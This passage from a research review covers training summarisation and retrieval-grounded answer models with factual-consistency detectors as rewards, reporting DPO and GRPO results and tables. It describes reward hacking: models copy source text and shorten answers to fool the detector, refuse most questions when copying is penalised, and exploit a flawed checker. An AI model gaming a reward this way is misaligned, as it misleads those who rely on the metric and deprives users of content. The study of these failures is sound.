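In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) applied a detector-based signal directly to summaries of news stories and Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that trains a model to prefer one text over another. The model writes two similar summaries of a document. For example, one might describe Zac Goldsmith as running for mayor and the other as running for mayor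 in 2016. Two automatic metrics score both summaries, and the pair enters the training data only if both metrics rank the same summary higher.

This improved the AlignScore and FactCC scores of all four models tested, including one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, although neither metric was used in training. One of the two training metrics measures resemblance to the source and so favors copying, but this bias matters less when the two summaries are nearly identical. *FaithBench* showed that AlignScore is poor at detecting subtle errors, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

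Ye and colleagues also found that the way the software chooses words can greatly change a model's score without any further training. The R1-distilled model's news summaries averaged an AlignScore of 82.5 when the software searched for the most probable wording and 60.2 when it picked words at random according to their probabilities. Two leaderboards could therefore give the same model different scores just because they use different settings.

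### Copying, saying less and refusing

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether models exploit detectors. They trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that the detector, a version of MiniCheck, classified as supported.

A copied sentence is almost always supported, so this reward favors copying. In *RAGTruth*, human annotators found that 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copies, the expected reward at those rates is

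87.8% + ρ × (98.1% − 87.8%)

A model that copies a fifth of its sentences from the source would score about 90%, and one that copies four fifths would score 96%, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

Qwen3.5-9B learned this quickly. The table shows its results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows the share of reference answers that appear in the model's response.

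| Training | Supported sentences (the reward) | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a stronger pull towards the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

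With plain GRPO, the model learned to copy sentences from the source, and the detector scored its answers as almost perfectly faithful. They were faithful in a sense, since a copied sentence rarely misrepresents its source, but they shrank to 14 words and lost much of their content. Penalizing the copying led the model to refuse most questions.

In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training with a badly flawed checker raised the share of responses that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the responses already exploited the flaw before training began, so GRPO had many bad examples to reinforce.

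Pham, Vu and colleagues reward only sentences that the model wrote itself. A sentence earns credit if the passages support it, less than half of it consists of copied runs of five or more words, and the question alone doesn't support it. The method compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer.

They trained four models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions. They measured the results with Gemma-4-31B as a judge and two other detectors, none of which was used in training. In the median case, the unsupported share of the model's own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences per answer rose by 46%. On ASQA, the share of reference answers that the trained models found stayed within about one percentage point of the untrained models' share.

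Human annotators found a change in the same direction, but a smaller one. On 250 questions, they judged 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of about a quarter. In a separate comparison of 75 pairs of answers, people preferred the trained model's answer in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, and the rest were ties.

Despite the gain, the models almost stop refusing, even when the passages don't contain the answer, because only written sentences earn credit. In those cases, the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. Gui and colleagues' reward has the opposite problem, since their model refused a fifth of the questions it could have answered. The new reward also makes no exception for benign additions.
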